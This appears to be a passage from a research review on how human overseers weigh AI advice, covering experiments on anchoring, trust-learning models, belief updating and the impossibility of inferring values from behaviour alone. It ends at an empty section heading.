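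Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested how the time people have to decide affects their use of an AI's advice. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, using details such as study hours and past failures. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and first had them practise on 15 students chosen to match that accuracy. In the main task, participants saw the AI's prediction for each of 36 students and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide.

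For eight of these students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, choosing cases they expected participants could judge for themselves. Participants rejected the false prediction 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The effect is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second. For the other students, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

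Time pressure had a similar effect on the pathologists. Their average weight of advice was 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with a ten-second countdown. They did not abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one more often under the countdown, but when they did, their average error was 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it.

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time when the AI was less confident. Telling people the AI's confidence as well helped them reject low-confidence predictions that were wrong, but overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, explains that this was because whatever made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong also made them less likely to follow it when it was right.

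Having much more time can even strengthen a wrong belief. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 hard questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each question's two possible answers were. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" (it was right 75% of the time). They revised their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and revised them again.

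Participants' own research made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a second wave of the study that paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, even if that claim did not settle the question. For example, the AI might correctly describe a legal rule but apply it to the wrong facts. Someone who looked up the rule would find the AI's description accurate.

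Half of the participants also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the AI to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

Another ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two got nearly 90%, beating all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while another two got less than 60%. Most of the 106 scored close to 75%, the score they would have got by accepting every answer.

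A different kind of help worked better in an earlier study in the same paper. In that study, 192 people chatted with a weaker model about similar questions, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Accuracy rose from about 55% before the chat to 71% after it, still below the model's 75%. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, but it made people more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

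### Anchoring or reasonable trust?

Collins objects to calling this behaviour anchoring bias. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and the practice round confirmed it, so participants had good reason to follow its advice. The fault lay with this information, which gave them a false belief about the AI's accuracy, and people can reason well from a false belief.

Rastogi and colleagues' own model shows how easily the two can be confused. It extends Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds suggested by each source of information:

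final odds = (odds from the student's details)^α × (odds from the AI's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ.

If α, β and γ are all 1, this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Anchoring on the AI means β is above 1, so the AI's prediction gets too much weight. Confirmation bias means γ is above 1, so prior beliefs get too much weight.

Suppose a student's details favour a pass by 3 to 1, the participant had no prior opinion, and the AI predicts a fail. If the participant believes the AI is 85% accurate, they should treat its prediction as odds of 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.7 to 1, for a fail. The combined odds are 1.9 to 1 for a fail, so an unbiased participant would agree with the AI.

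The AI was actually right for only 58% of the students in the main task, so its prediction was worth odds of about 1.4 to 1. A researcher who assumed that the participant knew this would expect them to predict a pass. To explain a prediction of a fail, the researcher would have to set β above about 3.3, and would report severe anchoring even though the participant had only believed what they were told.

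An unbiased person would also disagree with the AI more often when given more time, so the effect of time does not settle the matter either. With 10 seconds, a participant may notice only enough to favour a pass by 3 to 1. With 25 seconds, they may find enough to favour it by 8 to 1, which outweighs the AI's 5.7 to 1. The hurried pathologists had a similar reason to rely on the AI more, because their unaided estimates were less accurate under time pressure.

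A random number provides a cleaner test, because nobody has a good reason to trust it. Collins describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel stop at either 10 or 65, then estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. A 55-point difference on the wheel therefore produced a 20-point difference in the estimates, a ratio of 0.36. That is slightly more than the 30% that people typically move towards real advice. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but a weight of about 0.3 doesn't show that someone found the advice informative.

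None of the experiments with AI advice included suggestions that participants knew to be random. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators adopted suggestions at similar rates whether or not the suggestions were labeled as coming from an AI, so a special faith in AI probably doesn't explain why they adopted them. But the annotators may reasonably have assumed that whoever designed the task would suggest sensible labels.

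In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted more of the AI's errors when they had to type a replacement value to correct them. This requirement gave them no information about the AI's accuracy, and so no reason to trust it more, which means trust can't be the whole explanation. The result suggests that they were avoiding effort, although it doesn't show that the AI's figure pulled their judgment towards it.

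Anyone who noticed the three wrong figures at the start should have become more suspicious of the AI, but participants who started with these errors judged the later figures no differently from those who started with three correct ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have had firm opinions about AI, or may have judged each figure afresh. Some may also have missed the early errors. Participants caught about four in five simple slips, such as a figure from the wrong year, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot. Models that estimate trust trial by trial have to allow for errors that the overseer never noticed.

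Recchia and colleagues' study of online research comes closest to separating trust from bias, because participants gave their probabilities before and after the research. It was reasonable for them to become more confident after reading the answer of an AI that was usually right. But their confidence in wrong answers rose further after the research, which is harder to justify. New evidence should, on average, move someone who weighs it correctly towards the truth, so their confidence in these answers should have fallen.

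Even careful researchers could become more confident in a wrong answer without favouring the AI. The questions that the AI got wrong may be ones on which easily found sources are misleading, such as questions about a legal rule with a little-known exception. Testing this would require measuring how confidence changes on those questions among people who work without the AI's answers, in a larger group than the ten who did so here.

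Getting people to disagree with an AI more often may not help, even if they sometimes give it too much weight. Collins argues that people more commonly rely too little on good advice, and cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Collins also reanalysed data from another experiment, in which people could adjust a statistical model's forecasts. One group's changes made no difference to accuracy on average, and another group's made the forecasts worse. A reward model that treated all those changes as improvements would have learned to score the less accurate forecasts higher.

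## Can trust and starting beliefs be recovered from behaviour?

Calculating the weight of advice requires the person's first estimate, which most review logs don't contain. If an overseer sees an AI's label from the start and agrees with it, they may have adopted it or reached the same answer on their own. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) developed a model that estimates how often people do each.

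The model needs some cases that the same people judged without help. Tejeda and colleagues asked 60 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. Each person saw 256 images over four rounds, and each round had 48 images with an AI's suggestions on screen and 16 without. A typical image received 15 unaided answers and 45 aided ones.

One part of the model uses the unaided answers to estimate how likely each person was to get each image right alone:

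log odds of being right alone = s × ability − difficulty.

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the sigmoid function turns them back into a probability. The number s sets how sharply an image separates able people from less able ones. If s is 1 and the difficulty is 0.6, someone with an ability of 1 has log odds of 0.4, or a 60% chance of being right. Someone with an ability of 2 has log odds of 1.4, or an 80% chance.

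The rest of the model describes what happens when the AI's suggestion is visible. It assumes that people keep their own answer if it matches the AI's, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with some probability, which serves as the measure of trust. When the AI is right,

P(final answer is right) = P(right alone) + P(wrong alone) × P(switch).

Suppose that when the AI is right, both of these people give its answer 80% of the time. For the less able person, 0.6 + 0.4 × P(switch) = 0.8, so they switch in half of the cases where they disagree with the AI. The more able person would have been right 80% of the time without the AI, so they never switch. A developer who looked only at agreement would conclude that the two trusted the AI equally.

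Tejeda and colleagues let the probability of switching vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and which of three AI systems was in use. On average, one system was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate and one was more accurate. Using this model, they found that people switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the system was more accurate.

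To check this, the researchers had another 75 people give their own answer for each image before seeing the AI's suggestion, so any switch could be observed directly. The observed switches followed the same pattern as the inferred ones, although the exact probabilities differed somewhat. This is good evidence that the model can recover how a group uses advice, but weaker evidence about individuals, because nobody took part in both versions and the researchers could not compare a person's inferred switches with their actual ones.

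The model also assumes that people's own judgement is the same whether or not they see the AI's suggestion. If the word "elephant" helps someone make out an elephant in a distorted image, the model counts this as trusting the AI, even though they have checked the answer themselves.

It also assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 15 categories. Then someone who is right 60% of the time has only a 2.7% chance of independently making the same mistake as the AI. But a person and an AI may both tend to mistake a blurry cat for a dog. If they made the same mistake 20% of the time for this reason, the model would give an estimate from these images that the person switched in 18% of disagreements, even if they never did.

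### Learning how far to believe an AI's confidence

Participants in that experiment saw the right answer after each image, so they could learn how good the AI was, but the model assumes their strategy was fixed. Li and Steyvers (2026) modelled this learning in *Learning to Trust*. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgment was correct. They did this 50 times and earned one cent for each correct judgment.

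There were in fact equal numbers of dots of each colour, so watching the animation didn't help. Participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time for everyone, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of it:

| AI's confidence | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
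|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers assume that participants translate the AI's stated confidence, c, into a perceived accuracy, v, by the equation

logit(v) = b + w × logit(c),

where logit(p) is the log odds of a probability p. Here trust has two parts. Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers perceived accuracy whatever the AI's stated confidence. Sensitivity, w, sets how much the stated confidence matters. Someone with a b of 0 and a w of 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value, and someone with a negative w treats high confidence as a bad sign.

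The model estimated that participants started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69. Suppose a participant with these values sees the AI claim 90% confidence. The log odds of 90% are 2.2, so logit(v) is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.2, or 2.1, which makes v 89%. The participant then learns that the AI was wrong. Their prediction error is the outcome, counted as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, minus v. In this case it is −0.89. The model updates both parts of trust with a rule from research on conditioning:

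new b = b + (learning rate for b) × error

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × error × logit(c).

In the overconfident condition, the estimated learning rates after an AI error were 0.46 for baseline trust (b) and 0.05 for sensitivity (w). An error therefore lowers b from 0.60 to 0.19 and w from 0.69 to 0.59. The next time the AI claims 90% confidence, the participant estimates its accuracy at 82%. If it claims 50%, they estimate 55%, compared with 65% before the error.

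The learning rates were different when the AI was right, at 0.29 for b and 0.55 for w. Participants mainly lowered their overall trust in the AI after a confident mistake, and mainly learned to pay more attention to its confidence after a confident success. By the last trial, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 in this condition and risen to 2.5 in the underconfident one.

The model's predictions matched participants' answers on 75% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and it reproduced the improvement in all four conditions. Although nobody had asked participants about their starting beliefs, the model estimated that they initially expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence. Starting sensitivity varied so much (standard deviation 1.8) that the average of 0.69 is a poor guide to any one person's sensitivity.

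Treating these estimates as beliefs also assumes that people answer "correct" with probability v. Someone who thought the AI had a 65% chance of being right would say "correct" 65% of the time. But that person would earn more by saying "correct" every time, and if they did, the model would infer that they were almost certain. If participants tended to pick the answer they thought more likely, their starting beliefs would have been closer to 50% than the model's estimates.

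The reversed condition was the hardest, because participants had to learn that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of them as non-learners, meaning that their accuracy over the last 20 trials was no better than 60%. In each of the other conditions, fewer than 15% were non-learners. The learners in the reversed condition ended with an average w of −2.15. The non-learners ended at 0.01, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was right but had not learned that it was probably wrong.

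According to the model, the two groups started with similar sensitivity and adjusted baseline trust at similar rates, but they differed in how fast they changed their sensitivity, w. After an AI error, the learning rate for w was 0.50 among learners and 0.015 among non-learners. Two overseers could therefore see the same record of an AI's successes and failures and respond to its next confident claim in opposite ways. A developer would need to know how each overseer learns, as well as what they had seen, to work out how much they trusted the AI.

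### When reported beliefs don't move

Researchers can also ask people what they believe about an AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. The AI was right in 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the right answer and reported, from 0 to 100, how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time.

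The researchers compared these reports with a Bayesian benchmark. It treats a starting belief as if it came from a number of imagined earlier trials, S, so that a larger S means a firmer belief:

new belief = (S × starting belief + number of times the AI was right) / (S + number of trials seen).

They estimated S by asking participants, before each task, what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right and if it turned out to be wrong. For example, someone who starts at 70% and would drop to 64% after one error has an S of 10, because 10 × 0.70 / 11 is 0.64. Someone who starts at the same level but would drop to 47% has an S of 2. This recovers a starting belief more directly than inferring it from choices, but people often found the questions hard to answer coherently. For 280 of the 720 combinations of person and task, their answers did not give a usable estimate.

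Participants' starting beliefs also depended on the previous task. If someone's belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting belief for the next was 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy was quite different between the two tasks. So an overseer's trust in an AI's legal summaries may partly reflect how well it has been fixing their grammar.

On average, participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark. The slope was 0.494, where 1 would mean that reports changed as much as the benchmark and 0 that they didn't respond to the AI's record. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed all 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of the changes in reported belief were exactly zero, even though the average looks like steady but cautious learning. Among the reports that did change, the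 slope was 0.949, close to the full Bayesian amount.

People who usually ignore feedback but learn almost perfectly when they pay attention could have produced these reports, but so could people who learn too little from every error. Suppose the benchmark calls for a drop of 4 points after each of four errors. One participant ignores the first and third errors and lowers their belief by 4 points after each of the others. Another lowers their belief by 2 points after every error, but only moves the slider when it is 4 points out of date. Both participants leave the slider alone after the first and third errors and lower it by 4 points after the second and fourth. Their reports change by half the benchmark on average, and by the full amount whenever they move, even though the second participant learned half as much as they should have from every error.

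A report that stays at 70 therefore doesn't show that the belief stayed at 70. The person may have learned nothing, or they may have rounded their answer, grown tired of the question or thought a small change wasn't worth reporting. Biswas and colleagues describe the slope of 0.949 as a summary of the reports that moved, and don't take it as evidence that people are nearly Bayesian.

Some participants never changed their report during the 30 trials. The AI's results had been as surprising to them as to everyone else, so they had reason to change it. By the end of a task, their reports were about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 for the others. Still, reports across the whole experiment predicted when people let the AI answer, so they carried some information.

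These findings raise a doubt about models such as Li and Steyvers', in which trust changes a little after every trial. Their participants only judged whether the AI was right, so the changes in trust between trials come from the model's learning rule. A model in which trust stayed the same for several trials and then jumped might fit the same answers about as well.

### Trust as a belief and trust as a discount

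In everyday terms, trusting an AI less means thinking it is less capable. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) showed that trust in this sense can have no effect on a person's decisions. The result applies when people regard the AI's probabilities as calibrated, meaning that predictions it gives a 90% probability are right 90% of the time.

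Suppose the AI is answering a yes-or-no question and reports its evidence as log odds, x. A person who thinks the AI has a capability of τ expects x to be around τ if the answer is yes and around −τ if it is no. In both cases, they expect x to follow a normal distribution with a variance of 2τ, which is what calibration requires in this model. The evidence that a report provides is the logarithm of how much more probable it is under "yes" than under "no":

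((x + τ)² − (x − τ)²) / (4τ) = x.

The AI's capability, τ, cancels out of the formula. If the AI's stated probability is 90%, x is 2.2. With a τ of 1, the formula gives (10.24 − 1.44) / 4, which is 2.2, and with a τ of 4 it gives (38.44 − 3.24) / 16, which is also 2.2. Weather forecasts work the same way. A poor forecaster may rarely have enough information to forecast a 90% chance of rain. But if their forecasts are calibrated, it will rain on 90% of the days when they do, so even someone with a low opinion of the forecaster should take an umbrella on those days.

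When an AI system gives an answer without a probability, as many do, the person's belief about the AI's accuracy does affect how much weight the answer deserves. People may also doubt that the AI's probabilities are calibrated. Li and Steyvers describe this doubt with b and w, which they could estimate because the doubt changed people's answers.

Kong and colleagues instead define trust as a discount, β, which multiplies the AI's log odds when a person combines them with their own log odds. A β of 1 gives the AI's evidence full weight and a β of 0.5 gives it half. This is Li and Steyvers' equation with b = 0 and w = β. The discount can be estimated from people's decisions, but its value doesn't show why they apply it. They may think the AI is overconfident, dislike relying on a machine, or have read its answer carelessly.

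Kong and colleagues measured the discount with data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from an AI model (GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b) and gave a final answer. The analysis covered 315 people and 2,199 answers. The AI's help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, but the estimated β was only 0.285. Someone with this discount and no view of their own would treat a report of 90% as 65%.

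That probably exaggerates how little people trusted the AI. The model assumes they knew its log odds, which the researchers calculated from how often the AI got each question right over about 50 attempts, but participants saw only one response. If the AI was right on all 50 attempts, the analysis gave its evidence a probability of 99.5%, but participants had no indication that the answer was so reliable. A low weight may reflect this missing information. When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they still ended up with its answer about 70% of the time.

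Kong and colleagues' model also allows for correlation neglect, treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they partly come from the same source. Suppose an overseer has read a textbook passage that favours an answer by 3 to 1, and the AI favours it by 3 to 1 because of the same passage. The odds should stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. An overseer who neglects the overlap multiplies the two ratios to get 9 to 1, or 90%. If that overseer also gave the AI's evidence no weight, they would get the right answer, so low trust can make up for correlation neglect.

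The weight people give an AI depends both on how much they trust it and on whether they notice that its evidence overlaps with their own, so the two influences are hard to separate. To separate them, the researchers compare how similar people respond to two AI systems. Someone who notices the overlap should give less weight to the system that shares more of their evidence, while someone who neglects it should treat the two systems alike.

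In practice the comparison was not very informative because the overlap was small for both systems, about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama on a scale from 0 to 1. If each system were as capable as the person, full awareness would imply weights of 0.93 and 0.88, which are hard to tell apart in noisy data. Two ways of estimating awareness gave 0.315 and 1, where 1 is full awareness. Their estimates of trust were much closer, at 0.285 and 0.254.

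### Different reviewers and changing states

The average for a group of overseers may also not match any individual in it. If half of them accept every output and half accept 40%, the group's average is 70%. *Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a mixture model, which assumes that there are several types of decision-maker and estimates what each type does and who belongs to it. The model predicted people's decisions better than the methods the paper compared it with.

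In the example, suppose a new overseer is equally likely to be of either type and accepts three outputs in a row. Someone who accepts everything would always do this, while someone who accepts 40% of outputs would have a 6.4% chance of doing so (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). By Bayes' rule, there is now a 94% chance that this overseer accepts everything. If they do, their acceptances give no information about the outputs.

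One person can also behave differently at different times. In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li, Lu and Yin (2023) used a hidden Markov model, in which a person's trust is an unobserved state that can change from one decision to the next. This model also predicted reliance better than competing models. *When To Seek Help* (2024) applies the idea to people supervising a robot. In its model, trust is either high or low and changes with the robot's actions, the difficulty of the situation and the outcome.

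Suppose people rely on the robot 90% of the time when their trust is high and 40% of the time when it is low, and both states are equally likely at first. If someone steps in, the probability that their trust is high falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.60), or 14%. The robot then succeeds at its next task. If high trust stays high after 95% of successes and low trust becomes high after 20%, the probability of high trust rises to 0.14 × 0.95 + 0.86 × 0.20, or about 31%. Someone estimating the overseer's values could then give more weight to acceptances that came when trust was probably low.

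But it is researchers who name the hidden state "trust". The model only finds periods when a person relies on the robot more or less. Someone who is alert in the morning and tired in the afternoon may also go from checking the robot to leaving it alone. A two-state model could fit that behaviour just as well, especially if the robot's results happened to improve during the day.

People also make decisions that look irrational because they have forgotten something. Zhu, Katt and Kaski, in *More Than Irrational*, simulated users who had to look at an object in one room of a maze, remember it and walk to the matching exit. At every step, each memory of the object had some chance of disappearing. Users with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the exit. Users with a 40% chance of forgetting took extra looks before setting off, and those with a 70% chance turned back partway to check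 again. Users who forgot immediately guessed without looking.

To infer a user's rate of forgetting, Zhu and colleagues keep a list of possible rates and simulate many possible memories for each one. After every move the user makes, they raise the probability of the rates that made the move likely. The average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. During those steps, the method sometimes could not clearly distinguish rates such as 0.4 and 0.6, because users with these rates often act alike.

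These results show that behaviour can reveal both a false belief and the memory limit that caused it, at least with simulated users. An overseer who approves an essay score that breaks a rule on page one of the guidelines may likewise have forgotten the rule by page ten. But the researchers knew the maze, how forgetting worked and what every user wanted. Because they knew all users were trying to reach the matching exit, they could treat turning back as a sign of forgetting. If some users had liked the first room, turning back would have been much harder to interpret.

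### Testing whether a model can find the right values

Researchers can run a parameter recovery test before trusting estimates like these. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses*, a study of a test for implicit attitudes, describes the usual steps. Researchers fit the model to real people's behaviour, simulate new behaviour from the fitted values, fit the model again to the simulated behaviour and compare the two sets of values. If the two sets don't match, fitting the model could not have recovered the true values even for people who behaved exactly as it assumes.

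A model that estimated both the gain from a correction and the effort it takes would fail this test, because only the difference between them affects whether an overseer makes the correction.

Some models that separate prior beliefs from evidence do pass recovery tests. *Autistic traits, but not schizotypy, predict increased weighting of sensory information*, a study of visual perception, used one to check whether its model could tell people with weak expectations from people who gave more weight to what they saw. The correlation between true and recovered values was about 0.9 or higher for every parameter. But a high correlation doesn't show that the recovered values are accurate, because it would be perfect even if the model overestimated everyone's trust by the same amount.

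Recovery also depends on how much data each person provides. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, the correlation for one parameter was above 0.97 with 25,000 simulated trials per person and 0.85 with 200. Biswas and colleagues had only ten trials per person and task. They simulated people who followed different learning rules and checked how often their analysis could identify the right rule among the 18 they had compared. They identified the right rule for 60% of simulated people who never updated and 48% of those who updated only when the evidence was strong enough. For several other rules, such as gradually discounting new evidence, the rate was as low as 4%. Ten reviewed outputs are probably too few for a developer to tell how an overseer learns.

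A model can pass the test and still be wrong about people. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn each other's values, gave simulated players known levels of altruism and recovered those levels with a correlation of 0.89. The paper notes that this shows the model is internally sound, but only data from people can show whether it describes them. Similarly, Li and Steyvers' model could recover the beliefs of simulated participants who answered as it assumes, yet misjudge real participants who always picked the likelier answer.

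### When there is no answer key

Nearly all the experiments on AI advice used tasks with a known right answer, which participants were trying to find. Biswas and colleagues showed people the right answer after every trial because otherwise they could not have told whether someone's trust had changed because of the AI's performance or because the person was unsure about the task. Tejeda and colleagues needed the true category of each image to estimate ability.

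Values hardly affect people's choices in these tasks because everyone wants the correct answer, so a model can explain any disagreement with the AI by ability, trust or prior beliefs. Even the moral reasoning questions in ChatBench had an official answer, and a participant who rejected it on moral grounds counted as mistaken. When values can vary too, they become another possible explanation for the same choices, and theorists have proved that behaviour can't distinguish values from biases without further assumptions.

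Part of Tejeda and colleagues' approach still works without an answer key. Suppose an overseer working alone chooses the more formal of two emails half the time, but chooses it 70% of the time when an AI recommends it. If the recommendation never makes them switch away from the formal email, a developer can calculate, without knowing which email is better, that they switch to it in 40% of the cases where they would have chosen the other, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. But the overseer may have switched because the recommendation made them notice something they value, because they assumed the AI knew better, or because agreeing was easier, and any of these would produce the same 70%.

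## Can values be told apart from biases?

One entry in the essay log gives a developer one equation with two unknowns. Rearranging the formula for the weight of advice gives

c = w × a + (1 − w) × v,

where c is the score the overseer enters, a is the AI's score, v is the overseer's own judgment and w is the weight of advice, or the pull of the AI's score. The change from 80 to 70 fits a pull of 0 and a judgment of 70, a pull of 0.5 and a judgment of 60, or a pull of 0.75 and a judgment of 40.

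A second correction can determine both v and w if the AI's score is different. Suppose the overseer marks another essay that they would score the same as the first on their own, but the AI proposes 40 and they enter 50. Subtracting one equation from the other removes v and leaves 70 − 50 = w × (80 − 40), so w is 0.5. Substituting this into either equation gives a v of 60. A developer could create such pairs by deliberately varying the AI's score, and the overseer would never have to mark an essay unaided.

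This solution assumes that the pull is the same both times. If the overseer finds a 40 more or less believable than an 80, the pulls differ, and there are three unknowns but only two corrections. Any judgment from 50 to 70 would then fit both corrections. A judgment of 65, for example, would fit with a pull of 0.33 towards the 80 and 0.6 towards the 40. A third equivalent essay, on which the AI proposes 60, would help. If the pull is constant and the judgment is 60, the overseer should enter 60. If the judgment is 65, they would enter 60 only if they adopted the AI's score outright. Real scores also vary from day to day. If the overseer had entered 54 for the second essay instead of 50, the estimates would have been a pull of 0.4 and a judgment of 63.

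Even with exact values for the pull and the judgment, the developer would not know the overseer's considered judgment, which is what they most need. This is the judgment the overseer would give with adequate information, time and attention. If the overseer moves towards the AI's score of 80 because the AI is a good grader, their considered judgment of the first essay is the 70 they entered, but if the 80 merely anchored them, it is 60. Both kinds of overseer would enter the same scores on any number of essays, which is why the dispute over whether people anchor on AI advice or sensibly defer to it is so hard to settle from their answers.

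### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person with two functions. The reward function gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns that reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. The result is a policy, which states what the person would do in every situation:

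planner(reward function) = policy.

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. So a person's behaviour does not rule out any reward function. More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

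In the essay example, the policy for essays of this quality is "enter half the AI's score plus 30". At least five combinations of values and planners produce it:

| Score the overseer values most for the first essay | How they come to enter 70 |
|---|---|
| 70 | They treat the AI's 80 as good evidence and average it with their own 60 |
| 60 | The AI's 80 pulls their answer upward |
| None | They follow the rule automatically and don't care about the result |
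| Whatever the rule gives | They do exactly what they want |
| Anything except what the rule gives | They always do the opposite of what they want |

The last three rows are absurd, but they correspond to what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate explanations, which exist for every policy. They showed that we cannot exclude these explanations by preferring the simplest one, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

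Any program that produces a planner and a reward function can also produce the policy if we add one short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate explanations consist of little more than the policy, so they are about as simple as possible. This holds for programming languages in which such basic instructions are short. Someone could design a language that gives the true explanation a one-character name, but only if they already knew that explanation.

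Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. If we take the true planner and reward function, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before using them, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is only slightly longer. So an overseer who wants inaccurate scores but acts to achieve the opposite is almost as simple to describe as one who wants accurate scores and pursues them sensibly.

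Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because a full account of someone's biases contains a lot of detail. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A complete explanation would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

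This part of the case is weaker because it shows that the true explanation is complex, but not that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. If people's behaviour results from what they want and how they think, the shortest program for it may have to work out both. But the true explanation would then be only a few instructions shorter than its rivals, which is weak evidence about what somebody values.

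Adjusting the rule does not help much either. One suggestion was to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that a mixture would still pass, such as a person who wants nothing in half of all situations and wants to follow their own policy in the other half. Without further assumptions, an AI that goes on to act for the person risks a large loss. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

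Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values requires what they call normative assumptions, assumptions about what people want or how they pursue it that cannot be deduced from observation. People judge every day what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions.

A poker hand shows how much such judgments depend on assumptions. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat Alice's hand, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with both aims, even though they are opposites.

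We could learn which aim Alice had from how she reached her decision, if we knew what each step of her thinking represented. Watching her play when she knew Bob's cards would also help, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we make many normative assumptions whenever we interpret another person's behavior.

We can exclude the absurd explanations in the last three rows of the table with the weak assumption that people care about something beyond their own habits and are better than chance at getting it. This assumption doesn't help us choose between the first two rows, which are the ones a developer would take seriously. Choosing between 70 and 60 requires a much more specific assumption about when it is reasonable to rely on the AI.

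### What an experiment can add

Varying the AI's score for equivalent essays showed how much that score influenced overseers. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when such experiments can expose a bias that passive observation would miss. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, sees whether each choice succeeds, and learns which options are best, while an observer sees only the choices.

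Some of the users misread results at a fixed rate. For example, an option might succeed 60% of the time, while the user recognizes 90% of its successes and mistakes 50% of its failures for successes. The user then believes the option succeeded 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the time, and behaves exactly like an unbiased user for whom it actually succeeds 74% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that no method based on the choices alone can tell these two users apart better than chance, however many choices it uses.

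Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. The more confident users are in an option, the more of its failures they explain away. The observer can therefore test for the bias by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, but a biased user who was confident at the start will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues proved that if the user starts out confident enough, the observer can tell which kind of user it is after a finite run of failures, with as small a chance of error as the observer likes. They leave open whether choices alone could ever reveal confirmation bias.

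The same test can fail for a fixed bias. A user who overlooks some successes but recognizes every failure would see the same run of failures as an unbiased user and give up in the same way. The test also depends on knowing what the user is trying to achieve. A person who kept returning to a failing writing assistant because they enjoyed its style would look like someone with confirmation bias, even though they had not misread any of the results.

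### Inferring preferences and biases together

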